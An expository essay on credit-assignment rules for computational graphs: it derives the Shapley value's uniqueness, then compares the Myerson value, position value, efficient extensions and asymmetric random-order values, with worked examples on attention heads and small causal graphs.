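# Axioms for assigning credit in computational graphs, and which of them can hold together

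## The Shapley axioms and what a computational graph adds

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing an outcome among the parts that produced it together. Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can obtain jointly, and its standard solution to this problem is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It gives each player the average of what that player adds to the groups it might join. Economists and political scientists apply it to markets and votes. Machine-learning researchers apply it to predictions, treating the model's inputs as the players and the prediction as the outcome to be divided.

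The main argument for the Shapley value is a theorem showing that it is the only way of dividing the outcome that satisfies four modest conditions, or axioms. But the theorem ignores any connections between the players, while the parts of a neural network form a computational graph, a directed graph without cycles whose nodes compute values from their parents and whose last node is the output. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a component in an early layer may matter only because a component in a later layer uses its result. Someone who wants to credit such components will probably want further conditions, for instance that credit neither appears nor vanishes on its way through the graph, and that it does not change when the same graph is drawn in more detail. Whether any rule can satisfy these conditions as well as the original four depends a good deal on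 how one turns the graph into a game.

### Games and marginal contributions

A cooperative game consists of a finite set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a payoff function $v$, which gives a number $v(S)$ to every set $S$ of players, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) calls each non-empty set of players a coalition and the full set $N$ the grand coalition. It also notes that this description deliberately leaves out what the players did to earn the payoff. An analyst studying a neural network knows exactly which computation produced each payoff, but the game leaves this information out unless she builds it in.

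The marginal contribution of player $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$ is the change in payoff when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show in *The Shapley Value* why a rule cannot, in general, give each player its marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others. Suppose the grand coalition of all $n$ players earns 1 and every smaller coalition earns 0. Then each player's marginal contribution to the others is 1, so the rule would have to distribute $n$ when only 1 is available.

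One can repair the sum by letting the players enter one at a time and paying each what it adds on arrival. The payments then telescope to $v(N)$. The trouble is that they depend on the order of arrival: in the same game, the last player to enter collects everything. Shapley's solution is to average over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right],$$

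where $R$ runs over the orderings and $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in $R$. Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, describes the result as a sort of expected outcome, and that is a good way to read the formula: it is a player's expected marginal contribution when the order of arrival is random.

Many orderings put the same set $S$ in front of player $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the players after $i$ in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders, so an equivalent formula sums over coalitions:

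$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

The lecture notes *The Shapley value* give an example with three players. No player earns anything alone; players 1 and 2 together earn 90, players 1 and 3 earn 80, players 2 and 3 earn 70, and all three earn 120. If they arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, they add 0, 90 and 30. If they arrive in the order 3, 2, 1, player 3 adds 0, player 2 adds 70 and player 1 adds 50. Over all six orders, the contributions of players 1, 2 and 3 total 270, 240 and 210, and dividing by six gives their Shapley values of 45, 40 and 35.

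### Four axioms that leave one rule

Let $\phi$ be any rule that takes a game and returns a credit $\phi_i(v)$ for each player. The four axioms are as follows.

- Efficiency: $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Dummy: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$.
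- Linearity: $\phi(\alpha v + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi(v) + \beta\,\phi(w)$ for any two games $v$ and $w$ on the same players and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Some authors use "null player" for what we call a dummy here, and reserve "dummy" for a player who adds a fixed amount to every coalition. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, as Shapley did, because his first axiom covers both efficiency and the dummy condition. Additivity (the case $\alpha = \beta = 1$) is enough for the theorem.

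The uniqueness proof decomposes every game into unanimity games, for which the axioms allow only one assignment of credit. For a non-empty set $T$ of players, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns 1 to any coalition that contains all of $T$ and 0 to any other.

The proof first needs a fact from linear algebra, that every game $v$ can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of unanimity games, $v = \sum_T \alpha_T u_T$. A game on $n$ players is given by $2^n - 1$ free numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and there are also $2^n - 1$ unanimity games, so it suffices to show that the unanimity games are linearly independent. Suppose some weighted sum of them is zero everywhere although not all the weights are zero. Let $T_0$ be a smallest set with a non-zero weight, and evaluate the sum at the coalition $T_0$. Unanimity games for sets not contained in $T_0$ are zero there, and sets strictly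 inside $T_0$ have weight zero by the choice of $T_0$. The sum at $T_0$ is therefore $\alpha_{T_0}$, which is not zero, contradicting the assumption that the sum is zero everywhere.

Now take a single piece $\alpha u_T$.

1. A player outside $T$ never changes the payoff, so the dummy axiom gives that player 0.
2. Any two players inside $T$ make the same marginal contributions everywhere, so symmetry gives them equal credit.
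3. The credits must sum to $\alpha$ by efficiency, which leaves $\alpha/|T|$ for each member of $T$.
4. Linearity carries the result from the pieces to the whole game: $\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \alpha_T/|T|$.

So at most one rule satisfies all four axioms. The average over orderings satisfies them, so such a rule exists. The contributions in each ordering telescope to $v(N)$, a dummy adds zero in each ordering, exchanging two interchangeable players pairs up the orderings, and every marginal contribution is linear in $v$.

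We can check this with the three-player example. The pairs need weights 90, 80 and 70 to match their payoffs. These weights sum to 240, but the grand coalition earns 120, so its own weight is $-120$. Player 1 receives half of 90, half of 80 and a third of $-120$, which is $45 + 40 - 40 = 45$, as before.

All four axioms are necessary. Without efficiency, a rule could give every player zero. Without the dummy axiom, it could split $v(N)$ equally among all players, including those who contribute nothing. Without linearity, it could split $v(N)$ equally among the players who are not dummies. Without symmetry, it could fix one order of arrival and credit each player with their marginal contribution in that order. A computational graph has a natural order, because parents compute before children, and a rule without symmetry can use that order.

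*On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* says that Shapley's original theorem covered superadditive games, in which the combined value of two disjoint coalitions is at least the sum of their separate values. Networks easily violate this condition. If either of two components is enough to produce an output of 1, each has a value of 1 alone, but the pair also has a value of only 1. The proof above still applies to such networks because the unanimity games span all games, not just the superadditive ones.

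Another worry is that an analyst usually has one network and one input, and may not care how a rule behaves on every conceivable game. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the value of a given game $v$ even when they are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting subgames of $v$, which are copies of $v$ restricted to some of its players. This reduces the worry considerably.

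Linearity is the axiom with the weakest intuitive support. According to the lecture notes, players may behave differently in the sum of two games than in either one, so it is not obvious that their credits should add. This objection is much weaker when the players are parts of a fixed network, because they do not bargain or change their behavior. Linearity also lets an analyst compare an input with many reference inputs separately and average the credits, without starting again when the set of reference inputs changes (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021, *Shapley Flow*).

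### Turning a network into a game

The total to be divided is the difference in the network's output between two runs. One run uses a reference input, and the value each node takes in it is that node's background value. The other uses the input that the analyst wants to explain, and each node takes its foreground value. If the network computes $f$, the total is $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the foreground input and $\mathbf{x}'$ is the background input. In medicine, for example, the background might hold values typical of patients with a certain disease. Changing the background changes the game, and usually the credits.

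The simplest players are the inputs. Inputs in the coalition take their foreground values, the others keep their background values, and the payoff is the change in the output. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, describe this construction for transformers, with the input tokens (words or pieces of words) as players. Each coalition requires a separate run of the model, and the number of coalitions doubles with every added player. To save computation, they replace the true payoff with a substitute calculated from the model's attention weights and gradients. They state that the resulting Shapley values are exact for the substitute game but describe the model only as well as the substitute does. The axioms guarantee a fair division of whatever payoff the analyst chooses, whether or not it is the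 right one.

This matters a great deal when the players are internal components, such as attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information between token positions. The heads within a layer work in parallel. Each takes the layer's current representation of the tokens as input, and the model combines their outputs, processes the result further and passes it to the next layer. So a head in layer 5 takes input that heads in layers 1 to 4 helped to produce.

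If an analyst treats all the heads as a flat set, every node in the coalition takes its foreground value and every other node takes its background value, regardless of its parents' values. Suppose head A affects only a later head B, and B alone determines the answer. Whenever B is in the coalition, the flat game sets it to its foreground value, with or without A. Head A therefore never changes the payoff, and the dummy axiom assigns it zero credit, even though B could not have produced its foreground value without A.

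If we change the payoff so that B recomputes its output from what it actually receives, the answer changes only if both heads are present. This is the unanimity game on A and B, so each head gets $1/2$. The Shapley formula hasn't changed. Half of the credit moves because the payoff now depends on the wiring.

Wang and colleagues make the same point with an example from Judea Pearl. A model predicts whether a pavement is slippery from the season, the rain, the state of the sprinkler and the wetness of the pavement, but its output depends directly on only the sprinkler and the wetness. Methods that ignore the causal links among the four inputs give the season no credit, even though changing the season would affect the rain and the sprinkler, which would in turn affect the prediction.

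To put the wiring into the payoff precisely, one needs a rule for what happens when a connection is missing. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give one. They divide the edges of the graph into active and inactive ones. An active edge passes on its parent's updated value, and an inactive edge passes on the parent's background value. Write $E$ for the set of active edges, $x_i(E)$ for the value that node $i$ then takes, and $x'_i$ for its background value. The message from $i$ to its child $j$ is

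$$m_{ij}(E) = \begin{cases} x_i(E) & \text{if the edge } (i,j) \text{ is in } E, \\ x'_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and node $j$ applies its own function $f_j$ to the messages from all its parents. For the source nodes, which have no parents, Singal and Michailidis add an extra node with an edge to each source; if that edge is active the source takes its foreground value, and if not it stays at its background value. (Their framework also allows random noise at each node and averages over it. A trained network usually has no such noise, so it drops out here.)

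In this definition, a node's updated value can still be its background value. Suppose a graph has the edges $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_1 \to Y$ and $X_2 \to Y$, and $X_1$ is switched to its foreground value. If only $X_1 \to X_2$ is active, $X_2$ receives the new value and recomputes, but $Y$ still receives the old values of both its parents and does not change. If instead $X_1 \to X_2$ is inactive and $X_2 \to Y$ is active, no change reaches $X_2$, so the edge to $Y$ passes on the background value of $X_2$.

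With this rule, either nodes or edges can be players. A node is outside the coalition when all its outgoing edges are inactive. Crediting edges gives more detail, since a node may matter a great deal through one child and not at all through another. Adding up the credits of a node's outgoing edges always gives a credit for the node. In *Shapley Flow*, a coalition of edges is an ordered list of the messages sent so far, because the order in which values move through the graph can affect the output along the way.

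Assigning credit to edges also changes what it means for credits to sum to the total. Singal and Michailidis illustrate this with a linear graph: $X_2 = 2X_1$, $X_3 = 3X_1$ and $Y = 5X_1 + X_2 + X_3$. When $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1, $Y$ goes from 0 to 10. Of these 10 units, 5 travel straight from $X_1$ to $Y$, 2 travel through $X_2$ and 3 through $X_3$. The credits on all five edges add up to 15, because the units that pass through $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each counted on two edges. The sum is 10 only across a cut, a set of edges that separates the input side of the graph from the output side. At $X_2$, 2 units come in and 2 go out. This balance at every intermediate node is called flow conservation, and it holds automatically in a linear graph. It is harder to achieve in a non-linear graph, because the effect of one route can depend on what arrives by another.

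### Two small graphs

Two examples are small enough to work by hand and still separate the main methods of graph-aware credit assignment.

The two-route graph has edges $X_1 \to X_2$, $X_2 \to Y$ and $X_1 \to Y$. The input $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1, and $X_2$ copies it. The output has an AND version, where $Y$ is 1 only if both $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1, and an OR version, where $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is. In both versions $Y$ goes from 0 to 1, so there is one unit of credit to divide.

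Singal and Michailidis use the AND version as an example against an older approach, Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects. The natural direct effect is the change in $Y$ when the new value of $X_1$ travels only along the direct edge $X_1 \to Y$, and the natural indirect effect is the change when it travels only through $X_2$. Either route alone gives the AND only one input equal to 1, so both effects are zero, even though $Y$ changes by 1 when both routes are used. In the OR version, either route alone produces the whole change, so the two effects sum to 2, twice the actual change.

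Assigning credit to each route by removing it does not help. Wang and colleagues consider an OR of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1, and note that removing either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so both would get zero credit. In the AND version, removing either route destroys the whole effect, so both would get full credit.

The flat Shapley value avoids these failures by looking at every coalition. Let the players be $X_1$ and $X_2$, and set them independently, as if $X_2$ did not copy $X_1$. The payoffs are:

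| Coalition | AND version | OR version |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ only | 0 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the AND version whoever arrives second adds 1, and in the OR version whoever arrives first does. Each player is first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

in both versions. The credits sum to 1, as efficiency demands.

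The credits are identical in the two graphs, although the graphs respond in opposite ways to the loss of a component. $X_2$ receives half of the credit even though it only repeats what $X_1$ supplies, because the calculation includes combinations, such as $X_1 = 0$ with $X_2 = 1$, that the network never produces when it runs normally. Wang and colleagues describe one camp of researchers that accepts such combinations because they reveal how the function depends on each of its arguments, and another that rejects them because such inputs could not occur.

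The other example is the chain of copies, $X_1 \to X_2 \to \dots \to X_k \to Y$. The input $X_1$ goes from 0 to 1, and every later node, including $Y$, copies its predecessor. The chain can have any length $k$ without changing the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$. Wang and colleagues use a four-variable chain of this kind as a sanity check on their method.

### What a circuit analyst wants

In research on the internals of neural networks, a circuit is a small part of the computational graph that carries out a particular behaviour. An analyst looking for circuits, for instance by patching values from one run of the model into another, has reason to want all of the following from a credit rule.

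- Efficiency: the credits account for the entire change in the output.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same marginal contributions everywhere get the same credit.
- Dummy: a component that never makes a difference gets none.
- Linearity: the credit for a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of the credits for each output.
- Flow conservation: at every intermediate node, the credit on the incoming edges equals the credit on the outgoing edges.
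- Boundary consistency: an edge keeps the same credit wherever the analyst draws the line between the inputs and the part of the graph that she treats as the model.
- Prediction of removals: the credit of a component tells the analyst how much the output will change if she takes that component out.
- Dependence on the actual internals: the credit reflects the steps by which this particular network reaches its output, and not merely the function that it computes.

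## The Myerson value: credit when only connected players cooperate

In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977), the economist Roger Myerson added a graph to a cooperative game by keeping the payoffs and limiting which players can work together. In his graphs, which don't represent computations, the nodes are players, and an undirected link joins two players who can communicate directly. A coalition can collect its payoff only if its members are connected through links inside the coalition.

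Casajus and Kohl (2013), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, motivate the idea with a market for gloves. One player owns a right glove, another owns a left glove, and the pair is worth 1. The two owners can trade only through an agent. The original game assigns 1 to every coalition that contains both owners, with or without the agent, so she is a dummy and her Shapley value is zero, even though there is no sale without her. Head A was in the same position in the flat game.

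### The restricted game

Let $L$ be the set of links. Any coalition $S$ splits into connected components, the largest groups of members who can reach each other without leaving $S$. Myerson's restricted game gives $S$ what these components earn separately:

$$v^L(S) = \sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}(S, L)} v(C),$$

where $\mathcal{C}(S, L)$ is the set of components of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of $v^L$.

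In the glove market, call the owners players 1 and 3 and the agent player 2, so the graph is the line 1–2–3. The coalition of players 1 and 3 earns 1 in the original game. In the restricted game it splits into two single players who earn nothing, and only the grand coalition earns 1. The restricted game is therefore the unanimity game on all three players, and each gets $1/3$.

The decomposition into unanimity games shows the restriction's effect more generally. In a tree, exactly one path joins any two players, so a coalition connects all the members of $T$ only if it also contains everyone on the paths between them. The restriction therefore turns $u_T$ into the unanimity game on $T$ plus these intermediaries, who share the credit equally with the members of $T$. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a path-sharing rule of this kind for payoffs that arise from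 pairs of players on a tree.

According to *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (2026), the restriction leaves the game unchanged exactly when every disconnected coalition has weight zero in the original game's decomposition. The Myerson value then equals the ordinary Shapley value. This is always the case on a complete graph, which links every pair of players.

### Fairness

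Myerson showed that his value is the only way of assigning credit that satisfies two conditions. Let $\phi_i(v, L)$ be the credit of player $i$ in the game $v$ with links $L$.

- Component efficiency: the credits in each component $C$ of the whole graph sum to $v(C)$.
- Fairness: deleting a link $ij$ changes the credit of $i$ and the credit of $j$ by the same amount, $\phi_i(v, L) - \phi_i(v, L - ij) = \phi_j(v, L) - \phi_j(v, L - ij)$.

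The Myerson value is fair because deleting the link $ij$ changes the credit of $i$ and $j$ by the same amount. The deletion can affect only coalitions that contain both players, so any coalition that lacks either one earns zero in the difference game $v^L - v^{L-ij}$. The two players are therefore interchangeable in that game and, by symmetry, get the same credit. By linearity, that credit is what each loses when the link is deleted.

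For uniqueness, suppose two rules satisfy both conditions and disagree somewhere.

1. Pick a case of disagreement with as few links as possible. It has at least one link, because without links each player is a separate component and component efficiency fixes the credit at $v(\{i\})$.
2. Delete a link $ij$. The rules agree on the smaller graph, so by fairness they also agree, on the original graph, about how much more $i$ gets than $j$.
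3. Follow the links through a component. The gap between the two rules must be the same for every player in it.
4. Both rules give the component the same total, so the gap is zero, which contradicts the disagreement.

The argument does not use symmetry, the dummy axiom or linearity. It works for a single payoff function, as long as the conditions hold for all graphs on that function's players.

In *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980), Myerson justifies giving the two ends of a link equal gains by the equal-gains principle, the common idea that two people who cooperate should benefit equally from doing so. This is reasonable for people who can refuse to meet, but much less persuasive for attention heads, which have no such choice. Fairness also compares two graphs while holding the payoffs $v$ fixed. In a neural network, the payoffs come from running values along the edges,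 so cutting an edge will usually change $v$ as well. An analyst therefore cannot use fairness to predict what happens when she removes a connection.

### What becomes of the four axioms

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the restricted game, so it satisfies all four axioms for that game. Only linearity is guaranteed for the original game. For a fixed graph, every restricted payoff is a sum of original payoffs, so the credits are linear in $v$.

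The Myerson value violates the dummy axiom in the glove market. It also violates symmetry on the same line 1–2–3 in a game where any two players earn 1 together, all three earn 1, and nobody earns anything alone. The three players are interchangeable in this game, so each has a Shapley value of $1/3$. Under the restriction, players 1 and 3 earn nothing as a pair because they are connected only through player 2. Player 2 then completes the first successful coalition in four of the six orders of arrival, and the credits become $1/6$, $2/3$ and $1/6$.

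We can also check fairness here by cutting the link 1–2. Player 1 then gets nothing and players 2 and 3 get $1/2$ each, so players 1 and 2 each lose $1/6$. Player 3 gains $1/3$, which fairness permits because it constrains only the two players whose link was cut.

Efficiency fails on disconnected graphs. If two unlinked players earn 1 together and nothing alone, component efficiency gives each of them zero, while efficiency requires their credits to sum to 1, so no rule can satisfy both. On a connected graph the two conditions are the same, since the grand coalition is the only component.

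The failures of the dummy axiom and of symmetry are arguably desirable in a graph-aware rule, since the agent does deserve something. But the restricted payoff can also fall when players join, even if the original payoff never does, and this defect matters more for networks than for markets. Casajus and Kohl show this with three players on a line where every non-empty coalition earns 1, which makes the payoff an OR. Without player 2, players 1 and 3 form two separate components, each worth 1, so the restricted game assigns them 2, although the grand coalition earns only 1. Working out the credits gives $1/2$, $0$ and $1/2$, so the middle player gets nothing even though it could produce the entire output alone.

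Adding up the values of the components makes sense when each is a separate business with its own profit, but not when they share a network's single output. If two components can each switch that output on, the sum counts it twice. The same problem limits a result by Casajus and Kohl, who prove that a new link never lowers the credit of either player it connects, provided the game is superadditive. In the OR game, which isn't superadditive, each player gets 1 without links, and a link between players 1 and 2 cuts both of them to $1/2$.

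### Nodes of a computational graph as players

One can apply the Myerson value to a computational graph by treating its edges as undirected links. In the two-route graph, an edge joins $X_1$ and $X_2$, so every coalition is connected and the restriction has no effect. Each node keeps its flat credit of $1/2$ in both the AND and OR versions. The restriction still has no effect after adding $Y$ as a player, because the three nodes form a complete graph.

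In the chain of copies, the flat game has players $X_1, \dots, X_k$ and the output copies $X_k$, so a coalition earns 1 whenever it contains $X_k$. A single node counts as connected, so the restriction again changes nothing, and $X_k$ takes all the credit. Head A also still gets zero. The restricted game changes only the payoffs of disconnected coalitions, so it cannot correct a payoff that lets a late node take its foreground value with nothing feeding it.

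To get a result like the glove market's, the analyst has to make the payoff depend explicitly on the source, for instance by letting a coalition earn 1 only if it contains both $X_1$ and $X_k$. The Myerson value then gives every node in the chain $1/k$. If each node instead recomputes its value from what it receives, a coalition earns 1 only if it contains the whole chain. Each node again gets $1/k$, but restricting cooperation to connected nodes has no effect because the payoff already depends on the connections.

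In both cases a node's credit depends on how many copying nodes the analyst chose to draw. Adding one more lowers every other node's credit from $1/k$ to $1/(k+1)$. The Myerson value therefore lacks insertion invariance, the property that adding a node that only copies its input leaves every other node's credit unchanged.

Parallel components cause a different difficulty. Suppose two heads in the same layer change the output by 1 together but by nothing separately. They have no edge between them, so if they are the only players, both get zero credit, as in the case of two unlinked players. The analyst can connect them by making the output node a player, but then the output node gets a third of the credit just for connecting them.

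Making edges the players avoids this. *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* treats road segments as players and links two segments if they share an endpoint. If we treat the two heads' edges into the output the same way, they share the output node, so they form a connected coalition and each gets $1/2$.

### Links as players: the position value

R. Meessen introduced the position value in 1988, and *On the position value for communication situations* (Borm, Owen and Tijs, 1992) developed it further. It also treats links as the players, but then returns their credit to the nodes. A set of links $A$ earns $v^A(N)$, the amount the grand coalition earns when only the links in $A$ exist. Each link receives its Shapley value in this game, and half goes to each of the two nodes it connects. The usual definition covers only games in which a player alone earns nothing, which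 rules out the OR version of the two-route graph.

On the line 1–2–3 the three values compare as follows, with the credits in the order of the players.

| Payoff | Shapley value | Myerson value | Position value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if players 1 and 3 are both present | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |
| 1 if any two players are present | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 |

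The position value is the same in both rows. The first payoff needs both links and the second needs either one, so the games on the links are an AND game and an OR game, which have the same Shapley value. The Myerson value differs between the rows, and gives the middle player more when either link is enough.

The position value satisfies component efficiency but not fairness. If we cut the link 1–2 in the glove market, all credits drop to zero, so player 1 loses $1/4$ and player 2 loses $1/2$. Slikker (2005), in *A characterization of the position value*, replaced fairness with a condition called balanced link contributions. Suppose we delete player $j$'s links one at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, and add up what player $i$ loses. The sum must equal what $j$ loses in total when we delete $i$'s links in the same way. Here player 1 loses $1/4$ for each of player 2's two links,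 and player 2 loses $1/2$ for player 1's only link, so the sums are equal. Together with component efficiency, this condition determines the position value.

Myerson's 1980 paper gives a closely related characterisation of the Myerson value. It requires that if player $j$ gives up all its links at once, player $i$ loses as much as $j$ would lose if $i$ did the same.

Counting links still lets the chain of copies dilute credit. If the payoff requires both $X_1$ and $X_k$, each of the $k - 1$ links gets $1/(k-1)$. Each inner node then gets $1/(k-1)$ and each end node gets half as much, so every node's share shrinks with each extra copy.

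### Restoring efficiency on disconnected graphs

A whole computational graph is normally connected, but a selection of its nodes, such as the two parallel heads, may not be. The analyst may still want the credits for such a selection to sum to the total change in the output.

van den Brink, Khmelnitskaya and van der Laan (2011), in *An efficient and fair solution for communication graph games*, start from the Myerson value and divide whatever is missing equally among all $n$ players:

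$$\psi_i(v, L) = \mu_i(v, L) + \frac{v(N) - v^L(N)}{n},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the Myerson value. This is also a Shapley value, of a game that agrees with $v^L$ except that the grand coalition gets its original payoff back.

Their example is a research fund with a budget of 12. Researchers A and B can secure 3 with a joint proposal, A and C can secure 2, and B and C can secure 4, but only A and B are in contact. The Shapley value ignores who is in contact and gives A, B and C $3\tfrac12$, $4\tfrac12$ and $4$. The Myerson value gives them $1\tfrac12$, $1\tfrac12$ and $0$, leaving 9 of the 12 unspent. The new rule divides those 9 equally, giving $4\tfrac12$, $4\tfrac12$ and $3$. An earlier efficient rule by André Casajus, which uses a modified version of fairness, gives $3\tfrac14$, $4\tfrac14$ and $4\tfrac12$, so C receives the most despite having no contact with the others.

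Only the new rule satisfies efficiency, fairness and what van den Brink and colleagues call component balancedness. Players may get different credits in the full game than they would if their component were the whole game. Component balancedness requires the average change per player to be the same in every component. Dropping any one of the three conditions admits other rules. The Myerson value is fair and balanced but not efficient. Splitting $v(N)$ equally among all players is efficient and fair but not balanced. Splitting each component's payoff equally among its members, and then the surplus equally among all players, is efficient and balanced but not fair.

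*Efficient extensions of the Myerson value* (Béal, Casajus and Huettner, 2015) proves that the rule that divides the surplus equally is the only one that is efficient and fair on all graphs and agrees with the Myerson value on connected ones. The proof takes a graph with as many links as possible on which two such rules disagree. This graph must be disconnected. Adding any link between two of its components makes the rules agree, and fairness extends this agreement to the original graph.

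This repair has a serious drawback for someone crediting network components, because it can give credit to a component that does nothing. The two parallel heads now get $1/2$ each, as they should. But if the analyst includes a third head in the same layer that never affects anything, the surplus is still 1 and all three heads get $1/3$. The third head is a dummy in the original game and has no links, so it isn't an intermediary either. By the result of Béal and colleagues, an analyst who wants to give it zero credit must give up fairness, efficiency or the Myerson value on connected graphs.

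### Directed graphs and neural networks

All of these rules treat links as two-way, so reversing every arrow in a computational graph leaves the Myerson value unchanged if the payoffs stay fixed. Two nodes with a common child count as connected through that child, even though neither can send anything to the other.

In *A Family of Position Values for Directed Communication Situations*, Gavilán, Manuel and van den Brink (2022) allow a coalition to cooperate only if its members form a directed path. The directed edges are the players, and each edge's Shapley credit is split between its sender and receiver in a ratio that may be unequal but is the same for all edges. The rules in this family satisfy a directed counterpart of component efficiency and a version of balanced link contributions that distinguishes senders from receivers.

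This accounts for direction, but the path condition seems too narrow for most neural networks. Two heads that feed the same output node do not lie on one directed path, and nodes in these networks usually combine several parents. Other methods use direction by restricting the order in which players arrive or by following values along directed edges.

Some work uses the Myerson value to explain graph neural networks, which take a graph as their input. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024), the players are the nodes of the input graph, such as the atoms of a molecule, and the payoff is the model's output for a class. The restriction lets only connected nodes interact. *GStarX* (2022) considers the Myerson value for the same task and prefers it to the Shapley value because the Myerson value uses the graph, but adopts the HN value, which rests on a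 consistency condition instead of fairness. In both papers, the links belong to the input data, and the network's layers and units get no credit.

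## Asymmetric and causal Shapley values: credit to the nodes of a causal graph

The Myerson value gives the same credit whichever way the arrows point. To account for direction, an analyst can restrict the order in which players join, so that a parent always joins before its children, or keep every order and change what a coalition earns, so that setting one node also changes the nodes downstream of it. Researchers developed both methods to explain a model's predictions in terms of its input features, using a causal graph whose arrows represent influences in the world, such as the effect of age on education. The same rules apply to the nodes inside a network.

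### What remains without symmetry

If we drop symmetry and keep efficiency, the dummy axiom and linearity, we can still decompose every game into unanimity games, but a rule can divide the unit earned in $u_T$ among the members of $T$ in any proportions that sum to 1. With two players, the only free choice is player 1's share $\lambda$ of the game that needs both of them. The Shapley value has $\lambda = 1/2$. The choice $\lambda = 2$ also satisfies the three axioms, although it credits player 1 with 2 and player 2 with $-1$ in a game where both helped.

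Robert Weber excluded such rules in *Probabilistic Values for Games* (1988) by adding monotonicity: if no player ever lowers the payoff by joining, then no player's credit is negative. The rules that satisfy all four of these conditions are exactly the random-order values,

$$\phi_i^w(v) = \sum_R w(R)\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right],$$

where $w$ is any probability distribution over the orders of arrival. The Shapley value is the case $w(R) = 1/n!$. With two players, $\lambda$ is the probability that player 1 arrives second. The argument that nothing else satisfies the conditions goes as follows.

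1. The dummy axiom and linearity make player $i$'s credit a weighted sum of its marginal contributions, with a weight $p_S^i$ for each coalition $S$ that $i$ can join.
2. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative. To see this for a given $S$, take the game that pays 1 to every coalition strictly larger than $S$ that contains it. Player $i$ changes the payoff only by joining $S$ itself, so its credit is $p_S^i$.
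3. Efficiency makes the weights balance. The weights on joining the empty coalition sum to 1, and for every $S$ between the empty and the grand coalition, the total weight on arrivals that complete $S$ equals the total weight on arrivals that extend it.
4. We can therefore build an order at random, moving from $S$ to $S \cup \{j\}$ with probability proportional to $p_S^j$. The expected marginal contributions in this random order are the credits.

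Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) introduced this family of rules to machine learning in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They state the theorem without monotonicity, but the rule with $\lambda = 2$ is a counterexample to that version.

The only remaining choice concerns the order of arrival. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) consider an engineer who can ship the same feature either by building on an existing library or by writing everything herself. They prove that if credits are never negative, efficiency and additivity make the credit depend only on the payoffs of the route she actually took. The part of the payoff that belongs to the other route totals zero under the route taken, so by efficiency its credits sum to zero. Since none is negative, they are all zero, and additivity lets us discard that part. So an analyst who wants to credit a backup circuit that the network could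 have used but didn't must build the backup into the payoff, because no choice of $w$ will give it credit.

### Precedence constraints and hierarchical strength

Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern chose one member of the family in *The Shapley Value for Cooperative Games under Precedence Constraints* (1992). In their games, some players must precede others, and a coalition is feasible only if it contains all of its members' predecessors. Their rule averages each player's marginal contributions over the permitted orders, with equal weight on every order.

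Suppose player 1 must precede player 2, player 3 can arrive at any point, and the payoff is 1 only if all three are present. The permitted orders are (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2). The last player to arrive gets the whole payoff. Player 2 is last in two orders and player 3 in one, so the credits for players 1, 2 and 3 are $0$, $2/3$ and $1/3$. Player 1 gets nothing because it can never arrive last, even though there is no payoff without it.

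Faigle and Kern replace symmetry with an axiom based on hierarchical strength. The hierarchical strength of player $i$ in a feasible coalition $T$ is the fraction of permitted orders in which $i$ arrives last among the members of $T$. The axiom requires the members of $T$ to share the one unit of value in the unanimity game $u_T$ in proportion to their strengths. This fixes the credit in these games, and linearity extends it to all games on feasible coalitions, as in the proof for the Shapley value. Without precedence constraints, every member of $T$ arrives last equally often, so the axiom gives them equal shares.

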